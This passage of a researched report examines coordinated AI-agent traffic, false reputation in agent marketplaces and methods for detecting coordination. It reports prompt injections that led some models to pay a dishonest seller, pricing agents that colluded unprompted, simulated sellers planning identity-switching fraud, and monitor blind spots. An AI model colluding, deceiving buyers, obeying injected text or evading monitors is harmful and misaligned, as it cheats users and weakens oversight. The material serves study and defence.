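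Smaller sites have less spare capacity. Drew DeVault, the founder of SourceHut, which hosts software projects, wrote in March 2025 that aggressive AI crawlers were causing dozens of brief outages a week. The requests came from tens of thousands of mostly residential internet addresses, and no address sent more than one in any period that SourceHut measured, so a cap on requests per address would have had no effect. DeVault judged that the crawlers were collecting data for AI, but they did not identify themselves.

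That month the GNOME project, which makes desktop software for Linux, put a small computing puzzle in front of its code site. Over about two and a half hours, only 3% of 81,000 requests passed. An administrator took the other 97% to be from bots. The bots' true share may be somewhat lower, since some people leave while a puzzle is loading or block the scripts it needs.

This damage can be unintentional. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes from it in May 2024, at a cost of more than $5,000. A bug had made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly. If several companies crawl a site in the same week, unaware of each other, their crawlers amount to a flash crowd of machines. An operator who hides a crawler's identity after a site's owner has asked for it to stop is closer to an attacker, because the operator arranges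 the requests knowing that the owner does not want them.

### Agents that make the same choice

People's choices usually spread out because their tastes and habits differ, but agents' choices may spread out much less. Suppose 10,000 people each ask an agent to find a good restaurant for Friday evening in a city with 100 suitable ones. If every agent chose independently and at random, each restaurant would receive about 100 requests, usually between 80 and 120. If all the agents run the same model, read the same reviews and follow similar instructions, they may send most of those requests to one restaurant.

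Even a slight tendency to agree makes a large difference. Let N be the number of agents, p the chance that any one of them chooses a particular restaurant, and ρ the correlation between two agents' decisions to choose it or not. The variance of the number of requests it receives, a measure of how far that number strays from its average, is

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of sending the restaurant a request, and their choices are uncorrelated, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 10 requests. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 100, as large as the average number of requests. With perfect correlation, the restaurant receives either no requests or all 10,000. The effect of correlation on the variance grows with the number of agents, so a correlation too weak to notice among ten agents can account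 for most of the variance among ten thousand.

Using models from several companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing a restaurant is a different task, and users' preferences would lead agents to somewhat different choices, but models trained on much of the same text could well favour the same places.

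Agents can also send their requests at the same time. If 10,000 agents start work at nine o'clock because their users chose a round number, they may send 10,000 requests within a second or two. Spread over ten minutes, the same requests would arrive at about 17 a second. If the service fails under the load and every agent waits 30 seconds before trying again, they all retry at once. Programmers have long avoided this by adding a random delay before each retry, which also works for agents, but only if their developers build it in.

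A service would have trouble telling such a crowd from a Sybil attack. The requests arrive together, concern the same thing and use nearly the same wording, much like the prompts that exposed the distillation campaigns. But each may come from a separate, honest customer who doesn't know that thousands of others asked for the same thing.

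## Flooding and false reputation in agent marketplaces

In an agent marketplace, AI agents search, negotiate, buy or sell for people or firms. An agent choosing a restaurant, for example, relies on listings, offers, prices and ratings that other participants supply. A group can add many entries that each pass every check but together misrepresent the market.

Most of the evidence on flooding and false reputation in agent marketplaces comes from simulations. The main field data are public blockchain records, which contain many suspicious ratings but do not show what harm those ratings did.

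### The steps of a purchase

*Agentic Commerce World* (2026), which presents a test environment for such trades, gives an example. A shopper asks a buyer's agent to get a grinder for at most $100, and a seller asks a merchant's agent to accept no less than $90. Any price in that range suits both, but neither agent knows the other's limit. The buyer's agent searches a directory and contacts several merchants, whose agents reply with offers. It compares the offers, perhaps haggles, and pays. In a market with ratings, it then rates the merchant for later buyers to see.

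| Step | Status in late 2026 | What a coordinated group could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Public registries of agents, with mostly inactive entries | Attention, by filling the results with its own listings |
| Offers | Automatic price quotes in use; tailored offers mostly in experiments | Attention, by sending too many offers; choice, by sending them first |
| Comparison | Personal agents compare goods on ordinary websites | Choice, through the order in which options appear |
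| Negotiation | Mostly experiments | Prices, if sellers' agents act together |
| Payment | Protocols in use, mainly for very small sums | Sales records, if accounts pay each other |
| Rating | Public feedback registries in use | Trust, if accounts rate each other |

Personal agents can already shop. In November 2026 OpenAI gave its agents, called Dots, a wallet that sends a payment token instead of the user's card details. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user still reviews the items and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint, and that some retailers ban agents altogether. In December OpenAI extended the agents to Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), and they can now sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Because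 the user approves each purchase, a false offer has to fool the user as well as the agent, although the user may see only the offer the agent picked.

Programs can also pay each other without anyone's approval. Under a protocol called x402, a server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's program repeats the request with a signed payment attached. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 66 million such payments between March and August 2026. They totaled only $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

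Since January 2026, a standard called ERC-8004 has let anyone register an agent on a public blockchain and leave feedback about others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. Few appeared to be working, since only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service.

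Markets in which agents negotiate for both sides are still largely experimental. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long marketplace for employees in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran four versions at once, but participants exchanged real goods in only one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The participants were colleagues, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents cope with strangers who cheat.

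There is also no agreed way to allocate scarce resources among agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists protocols that let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity. It lists "Not yet answered" for the question of who gets the resource when many agents request it.

### Too many offers, and the first one

The most detailed study of how agents choose among offers is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation from Microsoft. It invented customers who wanted a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and gave each customer and each business an agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, exchange messages, receive proposals and pay.

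Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the requested items. If the requested dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 gains $22 at a restaurant that meets every requirement but loses $18 at one without the requested outdoor seating.

They tested nine models, all now more than a year old. Six were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other three were smaller open models: GPT-OSS-20b and two versions of Qwen3. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible total. With ordinary keyword search, agents did worse, but the commercial models still beat a rule that chose the cheapest business with the right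 menu and ignored amenities.

More search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of restaurants returned rose from three to 100, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but its choices did not improve either. Bansal and colleagues suggest that additional conversations with unsuitable businesses fill an agent's working memory and make a poor offer more likely to arrive early.

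Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3% of the time. The order of search results had much less effect on the leading models, which picked the three listed businesses about equally often. One small Qwen model favoured the business listed third.

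The test of search order used identical businesses. If the test of speed did too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first proposal, and the result shows haste rather than a bad decision. The losses with longer search results are better evidence that taking the first proposal can be harmful, though confusion may explain some of them.

These results suggest how flooding could work, but the simulation did not include it, because the extra restaurants were separate businesses rather than one party using a hundred names. A group that sent many quick, mediocre offers would exploit both weaknesses at once, but nobody has measured the effect. In principle, a marketplace could remedy the speed bias fairly simply by holding all proposals for a few seconds and delivering them together.

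Bansal and colleagues also let one business add invented awards and customer reviews, false scare stories about competitors, or prompt injections to its description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini mostly did too, though strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the smaller Qwen model were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. The larger Qwen model completed too few purchases to judge.

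Newer models still differ widely. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that in 6,156 shopping runs across nine models, only Claude Opus never bought an obviously fake deal. The problem also occurs outside tests. *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) describes assistants that steer shoppers to scammers' websites. All these cases, though, require only one false seller. Bansal and colleagues left coordinated attacks to future work, and their market had no ratings.

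### Sellers' agents that keep prices up

Pricing agents may not need an agreement to raise prices, whereas the drivers at Reagan National Airport had to agree to log off together. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which agents running on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In a simulated auction, sellers' agents colluded much more when they could message each other. According to the survey, most such evidence comes from simulated markets, and few studies observe agents trading together in a live one.

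High prices seem hard to sustain among many sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profits reached a mark-up of 36%. The mark-up fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Agents built on different kinds of algorithm did not sustain collusion, because the simpler kind could not recognize the other's pricing as a signal to cooperate.

Instead of colluding, competing agents can drive each other out of business. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms selling the same product for a year. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, largely because they undercut each other below cost. The surviving Gemini firms then charged more than three times the cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. Whether agents collude or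 ruin each other therefore depends heavily on the model and the market, and three runs per setting are too few to predict which will happen in practice.

Agents that drift into high prices independently are not carrying out a coordinated-request attack, because nobody coordinated them. But an owner who runs five supposedly rival sellers can coordinate their prices while they look like a competitive market, so the reassuring result for five agents would not apply.

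Telling agents to behave is a weak remedy. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive benchmark. A financial penalty brought prices close to the benchmark, and a new competitor that set prices at random pushed them lower still.

### One seller under many names

Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest party controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers saw a few listings at a time and could vote on a seller only after a purchase. A seller's reputation was the share of favourable votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of its accounts fell below 0.3, the dishonest party replaced that account with a new one that started at 0.8.

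The dishonest party took less than 5% of revenue with three false sellers and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. Even the higher figure is far below its three-quarters share of the sellers, so the agents avoided most of the bad cars. But trade also shrank, from about ten bids a round to six, which Karten and colleagues attribute to buyers who skipped suspicious listings. Part of the decline may instead be due to the drop in honest sellers from nine to three.

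Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the false sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. When Karten and colleagues instructed them to check each price and reputation against the description, the dishonest party's revenue share fell by about 30% in the market with six false sellers.

The starting score of 0.8 helped the cheat, because a new account looked better than one that buyers had already caught. A lower starting score would make opening a new account less attractive, but honest newcomers would then look like cheats.

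### Accounts that rate each other

In the car market, false accounts could not praise each other because only buyers could vote. Many reputation systems are more open. Suppose an honest repair service has 12 ratings from customers, with an average of 4.5 out of 5. Someone else opens 20 accounts and has each one give all the others a 5. Every account now has 19 perfect ratings, although none has repaired anything. If one of them then cheats a real customer who leaves a 1, its average falls only to 4.8, which is still higher than the honest service's average.

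A group of n accounts can give itself n × (n − 1) ratings, so doubling the number of accounts produces about four times as many ratings. An honest service needs another real customer for each additional rating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure and attributes it to counting endorsing accounts without establishing who controls them. It proposes disregarding endorsements that trace back to one party, which requires a way to identify that party.

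Xiong and colleagues found widespread signs of this in the ERC-8004 records. The standard prevents an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but that person can still rate it from other accounts. The researchers linked reviewer accounts whose first funds came from the same source and flagged them as Sybil accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
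| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged accounts wrote nearly all the ratings. Different people may control accounts that share a funding source, since a cryptocurrency exchange may send unrelated customers their first funds from the same wallet. But the largest linked groups also moved through long lists of agents and gave similar scores with the same labels, which fits automated reviewing better than independent opinions.

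The purpose of the flagged ratings is less clear. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so self-promotion cannot explain all of them. Some of the accounts may belong to services that score agents automatically. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether anybody lost money by trusting the scores. The sums at risk were small, because the median agent on Base whose payments they could trace had received 70 cents. But a rating there cost about a quarter of a cent, and one was typically enough to lift an agent's score above 90 out of 100.

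### Making false reputation expensive

A common defense is to accept ratings only from paying customers, and Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable payment or task. This requirement would exclude nearly all the ratings they found. It works less well when the buyer and seller are the same person, because the payment returns to the attacker. Ramji and colleagues estimate that an attacker could take first place in one simple ranking based on customers' spending for two cents in fees.

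A seller that posts a deposit can lose that money permanently. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods of high or low quality. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality item and $6 on a low-quality one sold as high quality. In one version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the deposit if the claim was false, which turned the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss. At these figures, a seller that posts deposits earns less on average by lying than by being honest once buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of the false claims.

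Over five runs, counterfeit sales averaged 45.8 with ratings alone and 14.0 with ratings and deposits. Transactions rose from 357 to about 462, so a drop in trade does not explain the decline in fraud. Adding deposits helped less when the simulated sellers faced a price war, with 8.0 counterfeit sales compared with 9.8 under ratings alone.

Lei and colleagues also asked sellers in the market without deposits about their plans. About 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, and all planned to exploit the end of the game, though the questions may have suggested some of these ideas. A deposit on each claim makes a new identity less useful to a cheat, because the penalty no longer depends on future reputation. Deposits suit claims that a buyer can check after the sale, but are harder to apply to advice or research whose quality is a matter of opinion.

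Another approach lets trust spread only from participants the buyer already knows. Ramji and colleagues, who did the work at the payments company Circle, designed a system that needs only existing payment records. Suppose a buyer has paid a known translation service $4. Another customer has paid that service $1 and a new provider $8. The simplest version of the score gives the new provider, through that customer,

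trust = smallest of ($4, $1, $8) = $1

An attacker who poses as the other customer can raise the last figure almost for free by paying itself, but raising the middle figure is expensive because the money goes to a business the attacker does not own. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker who spends m dollars at the buyer's known providers cannot obtain a score above m, however many accounts it creates. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar principle to payment limits, so adding false accounts that vouch for each other does not raise them.

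The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers and that no honest customer has paid the provider the attacker wants to promote. Its guarantee does not cover an attacker who first runs a good, cheap service and later uses it to recommend a bad one.

Ramji and colleagues tested the system on real payments with simulated attackers. They looked at 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. Their best version gave first place to the provider the buyer chose in about 23% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. An attacker would have to spend $8,259 to take first place for all 813 buyers, a fifth of what those buyers had spent in 90 days. A standard method that recommends what similar customers bought was equally accurate, but an attacker could defeat it for $358.

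A fifth of the buyers' spending is a substantial cost, but an attacker could still make money if the expected profit were higher. Targeting one buyer is cheaper, since first place for the largest single buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The test measured whether the system predicted what buyers would choose, not whether they were happy with their choices.

This kind of trust works least well for newcomers. A buyer with no payment history has no known providers to start from, and a new provider has no score until a customer connected to the buyer has paid it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a curated list, so someone still has to check providers before buyers can rely on payment records.

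## Detecting coordination when every request is valid

A service that checks each request separately cannot detect that thousands of them are coordinated. Suppose a classifier scores each ride booking from 0 (harmless) to 1 (suspicious). Fifty pranksters order cars to one street, fifty concertgoers order cars to a similar street, and every booking scores 0.01. The two sets of scores are identical, so no rule based on the scores alone can tell the groups apart.

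A detector therefore has to compare requests or accounts with each other. But honest people also want the same things at the same time, so the detector needs a kind of similarity that is common among coordinated accounts and rare among everyone else.

### Crowds and attacks on websites

Website operators faced this problem first. Jung and colleagues found that flash crowds, which are surges of real visitors, come from familiar parts of the internet far more often than the Code Red worm did. They recommended that an overloaded server choose which requests to drop based on whether it had seen the sender's network before the surge and how fast the sender makes requests. The server has to look at networks because most individual visitors were new even in the real crowds.

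The request rate helps distinguish people from infected machines. People send requests more slowly when a website slows down, but machines infected with Code Red kept sending exactly three or six a minute. A ride service could similarly check whether customers give up as the wait grows, as people who want a ride tend to do.

Jung and colleagues acknowledged that their rule is biased against people on small networks, which a site is less likely to have seen before. They accepted this because an overloaded server turns some visitors away in any case. The argument is weaker for a service that still has spare capacity.

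Later attackers copied the browsing of ordinary visitors. Kandula, Katabi and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Botz-4-Sale* that such requests "differ from the legitimate ones in intent but not in content". Their system, Kill-Bots, looks at how each new visitor reacts to a picture puzzle, which it shows when the server becomes overloaded. People solve the puzzle, or try a few times and leave. An attacker's programs keep sending requests without solving it, because they are there to overload the server. Kill-Bots blocks any internet address that accumulates 32 unanswered puzzles. Once it stops finding new addresses to block, it removes the puzzles, so people who could not or would not solve them can use the site again.

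There are many such people. When Kandula and colleagues put the puzzle on their research group's website, 55% of visitors answered it, as did 74% of those who looked at more than one page. Some of those who didn't were probably programs, but a site that admitted only visitors who solved the puzzle would clearly lose real people.

Kill-Bots can also block honest people who share an internet address with an infected machine, as people in one office often do. It assumes that the attacker's programs cannot solve its puzzles, which is a poor assumption now that a capable AI agent may solve them for the attacker. An honest customer's agent that fails the puzzles and keeps trying would also behave just like the programs Kill-Bots blocks.

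Neither method would have caught the San Francisco prank. The participants were people, each apparently sent one order, and they could have passed any puzzle.

### Accounts that act together

Services with accounts can compare customers' activity over weeks. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system Facebook used to find accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time. It ran on five kinds of activity at Facebook and Instagram, including page "likes" and photo uploads.

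SynchroTrap records each action as a triple (U, T, C). U is the account, T is the time, and C is what Cao and colleagues call a constraint object, something the attacker cannot easily vary. C might be the internet address the account uses, or the page that the attacker has promised to promote. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same C and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The system then compares each pair of accounts:

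similarity = matched actions / (first account's actions + second account's actions − matched actions)

The Jaccard similarity of two accounts is the number of actions they share divided by the number of distinct actions across both. It is 0 when they have nothing in common and 1 when all their actions match. If one account makes ten bookings in a week, another makes eight, and they have six in common, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5.

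The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats all accounts connected by a chain of links as one cluster. If account A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are in the same cluster even if A and C never acted at the same time. This method, called single-linkage clustering, can find a campaign whose accounts work in shifts, but it can also pull in an honest account that happens to resemble one member. Facebook therefore discarded small clusters and kept those with more than about 200 accounts. Nearly all the accounts in the clusters it kept turned out to be malicious.

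In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts flagged | Sampled accounts confirmed as malicious | Flagged accounts that other methods had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 76% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 89% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No comparison |
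| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 98% |

The last column is a good reason to look at groups, because Facebook's existing methods mostly checked for abrupt changes in activity. The results do not show how many coordinated accounts SynchroTrap missed, since nobody had a full list of them.

Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among the app-installation accounts that staff reviewed, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owners, while 29% were fake. An identity check at sign-up would not have stopped the attackers who took over real accounts.

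Cao and colleagues attribute the synchrony to money. An attacker has a limited number of machines and often a customer with a deadline, such as a certain number of followers by Friday, so spreading the work out costs more and earns less. They also prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one object without detection, but it is too high to matter in practice. With one-hour windows over a week, the limit has 50 digits. The protection comes from the attacker's costs, so it is weaker against an attacker with plenty of time or no interest in profit.

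### What a single booking cannot show

SynchroTrap was not built to catch short attacks. Its weekly analysis took up to about 15 hours, and Cao and colleagues left detecting sudden bursts to other systems. Fifty robotaxi bookings in one evening would also fall well below its minimum cluster size.

Speeding up detection and lowering the minimum would not be enough. If two people each make one booking, at the same place and time, their similarity is 1 / (1 + 1 − 1) = 1, the highest possible score, whether they are pranksters or strangers leaving a concert. The measure becomes useful only when accounts have a longer history, because strangers who leave the same concert are unlikely to make matching bookings all week.

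A detector can also look for other links between requests, such as a shared device or payment card. Lyft compared phone numbers to connect cancelled rides with Uber's recruiters, and shared payment methods helped expose one of the distillation campaigns against Claude. But each link can have an innocent explanation. A family may share a card, and a company may pay for all its employees' rides. Internet addresses are especially weak evidence on their own. Most of the addresses used to reach Facebook had fewer than 100 active users a day, but a few had more than 100,000 each.

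AI agents could weaken even the evidence from long histories. SynchroTrap relies on honest users doing varied things at varied times, which may not hold for customers whose agents run the same model on the same schedule.

### Graphs of riders, drivers and trips

A graph can combine several kinds of link, whereas pairwise comparison uses one at a time. In a graph of a ride service, the points (called nodes) might be passengers, drivers and trips, with lines connecting each trip to the people involved. Other lines could connect accounts that share a card or a phone.

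Hewageegana, Harischandra and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection in Ride Hailing*, review programs that learn to spot fraud in such graphs. Each node starts with a list of numbers, such as an account's age and how often it cancels. A graph neural network then updates every node's list in rounds. In a simple version,

new numbers for a node = f(its own numbers, average of its neighbours' numbers)

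The network learns the function f from past cases that people have labelled as fraud or honest use. After one round, a node's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, and after two rounds they also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. An account that cancels two rides a month looks ordinary by itself, but if it shares a card with 20 other accounts that cancel on the same drivers, the network can learn to give it a higher score.

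Fraud is rare, which makes training difficult. If one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, a program that calls every account honest is right 99.9% of the time and catches nobody. A common remedy is to penalise some mistakes more than others:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ [w₁ × y × log p + w₀ × (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of accounts, y is 1 for fraud and 0 for honest use, and p is the network's estimated probability of fraud. Training minimizes the loss. If w₁ is much larger than w₀, a missed fraud adds more to the loss than a false alarm does, so the rare fraud cases have more influence on training. The network will also tend to flag more honest accounts.

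Fraudsters also camouflage their activity by mixing it with legitimate transactions. An account that also takes real rides has many honest neighbours as well as suspicious ones, and averaging over all of them can hide the suspicious ones. Some newer networks therefore combine an account's immediate surroundings with patterns across the whole graph. Fraud also changes, so a network trained on past cases may miss new kinds.

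There is little evidence that any of this works for ride fleets. Hewageegana and colleagues found no published work that applied graph neural networks directly to ride-hailing fraud. The three networks they compare in detail were tested on credit-card payments, reviews on Amazon and Yelp, and accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo. The one they consider most suitable for ride-hailing had been tested only on the reviews.

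Most of the frauds they list also differ from a coordinated-request attack. Drivers fake their location to get more work, take long routes to raise the fare, or persuade passengers to pay outside the app. The closest case is ride collusion, in which a driver and a false passenger collect a bonus by booking trips that never take place. These bookings leave a lasting link between the two accounts, whereas a group of pranksters who each book once leaves much less for graph analysis to detect.

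Speed is less of an obstacle than it was for SynchroTrap. The survey cites Spade, a system that updates its record of tightly connected groups as new transactions arrive and can identify a suspicious group within milliseconds. The service still has to decide whether that group is carrying out an attack.

### Clustering conversations

AI services can compare the text of requests as well as their timing and payment details. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes how Anthropic uses its model Claude to look for patterns across large numbers of conversations.

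Clio first has a model describe each conversation's topic in a short phrase. It converts the phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the phrases have similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups conversations with similar embeddings. A model titles the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad topic such as "writing" to much more specific ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which makes frequent checks affordable.

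In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and marketers have ordinary reasons to ask for keywords. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of one coordinated operation, and removed them. Another cluster led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude without permission.

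Clio groups conversations by meaning, so changing the wording is not enough to escape a group. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the operations used formats that would have evaded a simple search for matching text. But similar meaning does not prove a common organiser, and in the keyword case people established the coordination after Clio found the cluster.

Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio cannot reliably determine why somebody made a request, and that its model may misread a conversation or give a mixed group a misleading title. They treat its results as leads to investigate, and when they wrote the paper, Anthropic took no automatic action based only on a Clio cluster.

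### Summaries of summaries

Some harmful activity consists of many small steps by one user. A click farm, for example, clicks on online ads in bulk so that advertisers pay for attention no real customer gave. An AI agent that can operate a computer could do this work, but a request to click a button might equally come from a developer testing a website.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains how Anthropic approached this problem after it let Claude operate computers in October 2024. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then read them together and report on the overall pattern. In the report, the model rates the potential harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusions.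 If a human reviewer finds the report convincing, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

A summary such as "clicked an advertisement and closed the page" is unremarkable on its own, but 300 of them in one report suggest a click farm. The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, Anthropic's monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned. Apart from deliberate tests, the worst activity the monitor had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

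The reports usually cover one user at a time. If a click farm spread its work over 1,000 accounts, each report might describe what looks like a small, plausible test. Anthropic also uses Clio, which is better suited to that case because it compares users, though it examines each conversation in less depth.

### Accuracy figures that do not compare

Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries with the original interactions. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of click farms the system catches. Sumers and colleagues also checked the final harm ratings against human judgment, but published no figures for that check.

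*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did measure detection. Its test, CUAHarm, gives AI agents harmful tasks on an isolated computer, such as disabling its firewall, while a second model monitors what they do. In the first version of the study, monitors caught 72% of the harmful tasks on average, and hierarchical summarization improved detection by at most 4%, or two of the 52 tasks. The revised version, which added newer agents and another monitor, put the average at 77% and the gain from summarization at up to 13%. All the monitors are now more than a year old.

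An accurate summary of an agent's commands may not be enough to reveal that they are harmful. Tian and colleagues told an agent to secretly copy a user's photos so that somebody could later take them without permission. A monitor given the agent's reasoning flagged the task. A monitor given only the commands correctly described them as copying pictures into an upload folder, but classified them as harmless. The same commands could have come from a user backing up their photos.

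| System or test | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SynchroTrap | 99% to 100% | Flagged accounts, in samples, that staff confirmed as malicious |
| Clio | 94% | Invented conversations that it sorted into the right broad category |
| Hierarchical summarization | 96% and 98% | Summaries that staff found accurate enough and complete enough |
| CUAHarm | 72%, later 77% | Harmful tasks by a single agent that a monitor flagged |

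None of these figures is the share of coordinated attacks that a system detects. CUAHarm comes closest, but each of its tasks is harmful by itself. A set of valid requests may be harder to catch because no single request is harmful, or easier because there are more requests to compare. CUAHarm also leaves out how often the monitors flag harmless work, so a monitor could score 100% by flagging everything.

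### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter because innocent groups vastly outnumber attacks. *Going Viral* (Wendell and Freedman, 2011) examines thousands of flash crowds on one content delivery network. *Modelling Web-server Flash Events* (Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues, 2012) notes that operators can mistake them for attacks.

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 dense clusters, meaning groups of accounts with unusually many links to each other. One in 1,000 clusters is an attack. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of innocent clusters.

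| | Clusters | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Innocent groups | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged clusters are attacks, so the detector is right about 4.5% of the time when it raises an alarm. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of clusters that are attacks (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

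Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more attacks. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only 4.8% of its alarms would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent cluster in 1,000. To match SynchroTrap's 99%, with the same base rate and detection rate, it could flag only about one in 100,000. SynchroTrap could be that selective because it waited for a week of evidence and ignored small groups, so it would miss a short prank.

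Combining two signals works better when their errors are unrelated. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, about 90 attacks and 40 innocent clusters would fail both, and 69% of the alarms would be real. But errors are often related. People leaving a stadium book at the same time, from the same place and perhaps through the same Wi-Fi network, so a crowd that fails one test is likely to fail the others. Combining timing with a shared payment card is more useful, because most strangers in a crowd do not share a card.

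The base rate also depends on which clusters the service examines. If a first check raises the share of attacks among the remaining clusters to one in 20, the original detector's flags will be correct 71% of the time. An attack in progress elsewhere in the city, or a threat from a known group, could also justify assuming a higher base rate.

### Refusing people automatically

A detector whose flags are right only 4.5% of the time can still be useful to an investigator. Staff can examine about 2,100 flagged clusters and find 95 of the 100 attacks, rather than examine all 100,000 clusters. But using the same detector to refuse service automatically would do great harm. If each of the 1,998 innocent clusters it flagged contained 200 people, it would turn away about 400,000 people to stop 95 attacks.

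The errors would also affect some people more than others. Jung and colleagues' rule disadvantages people on small networks, and Kill-Bots disadvantages those who share an address. Clio revealed a similar pattern in Anthropic's ordinary classifiers, which judge conversations individually. These classifiers repeatedly flagged harmless requests for help with job applications and for statistics for monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A customer who resembles a typical false alarm may be refused repeatedly.

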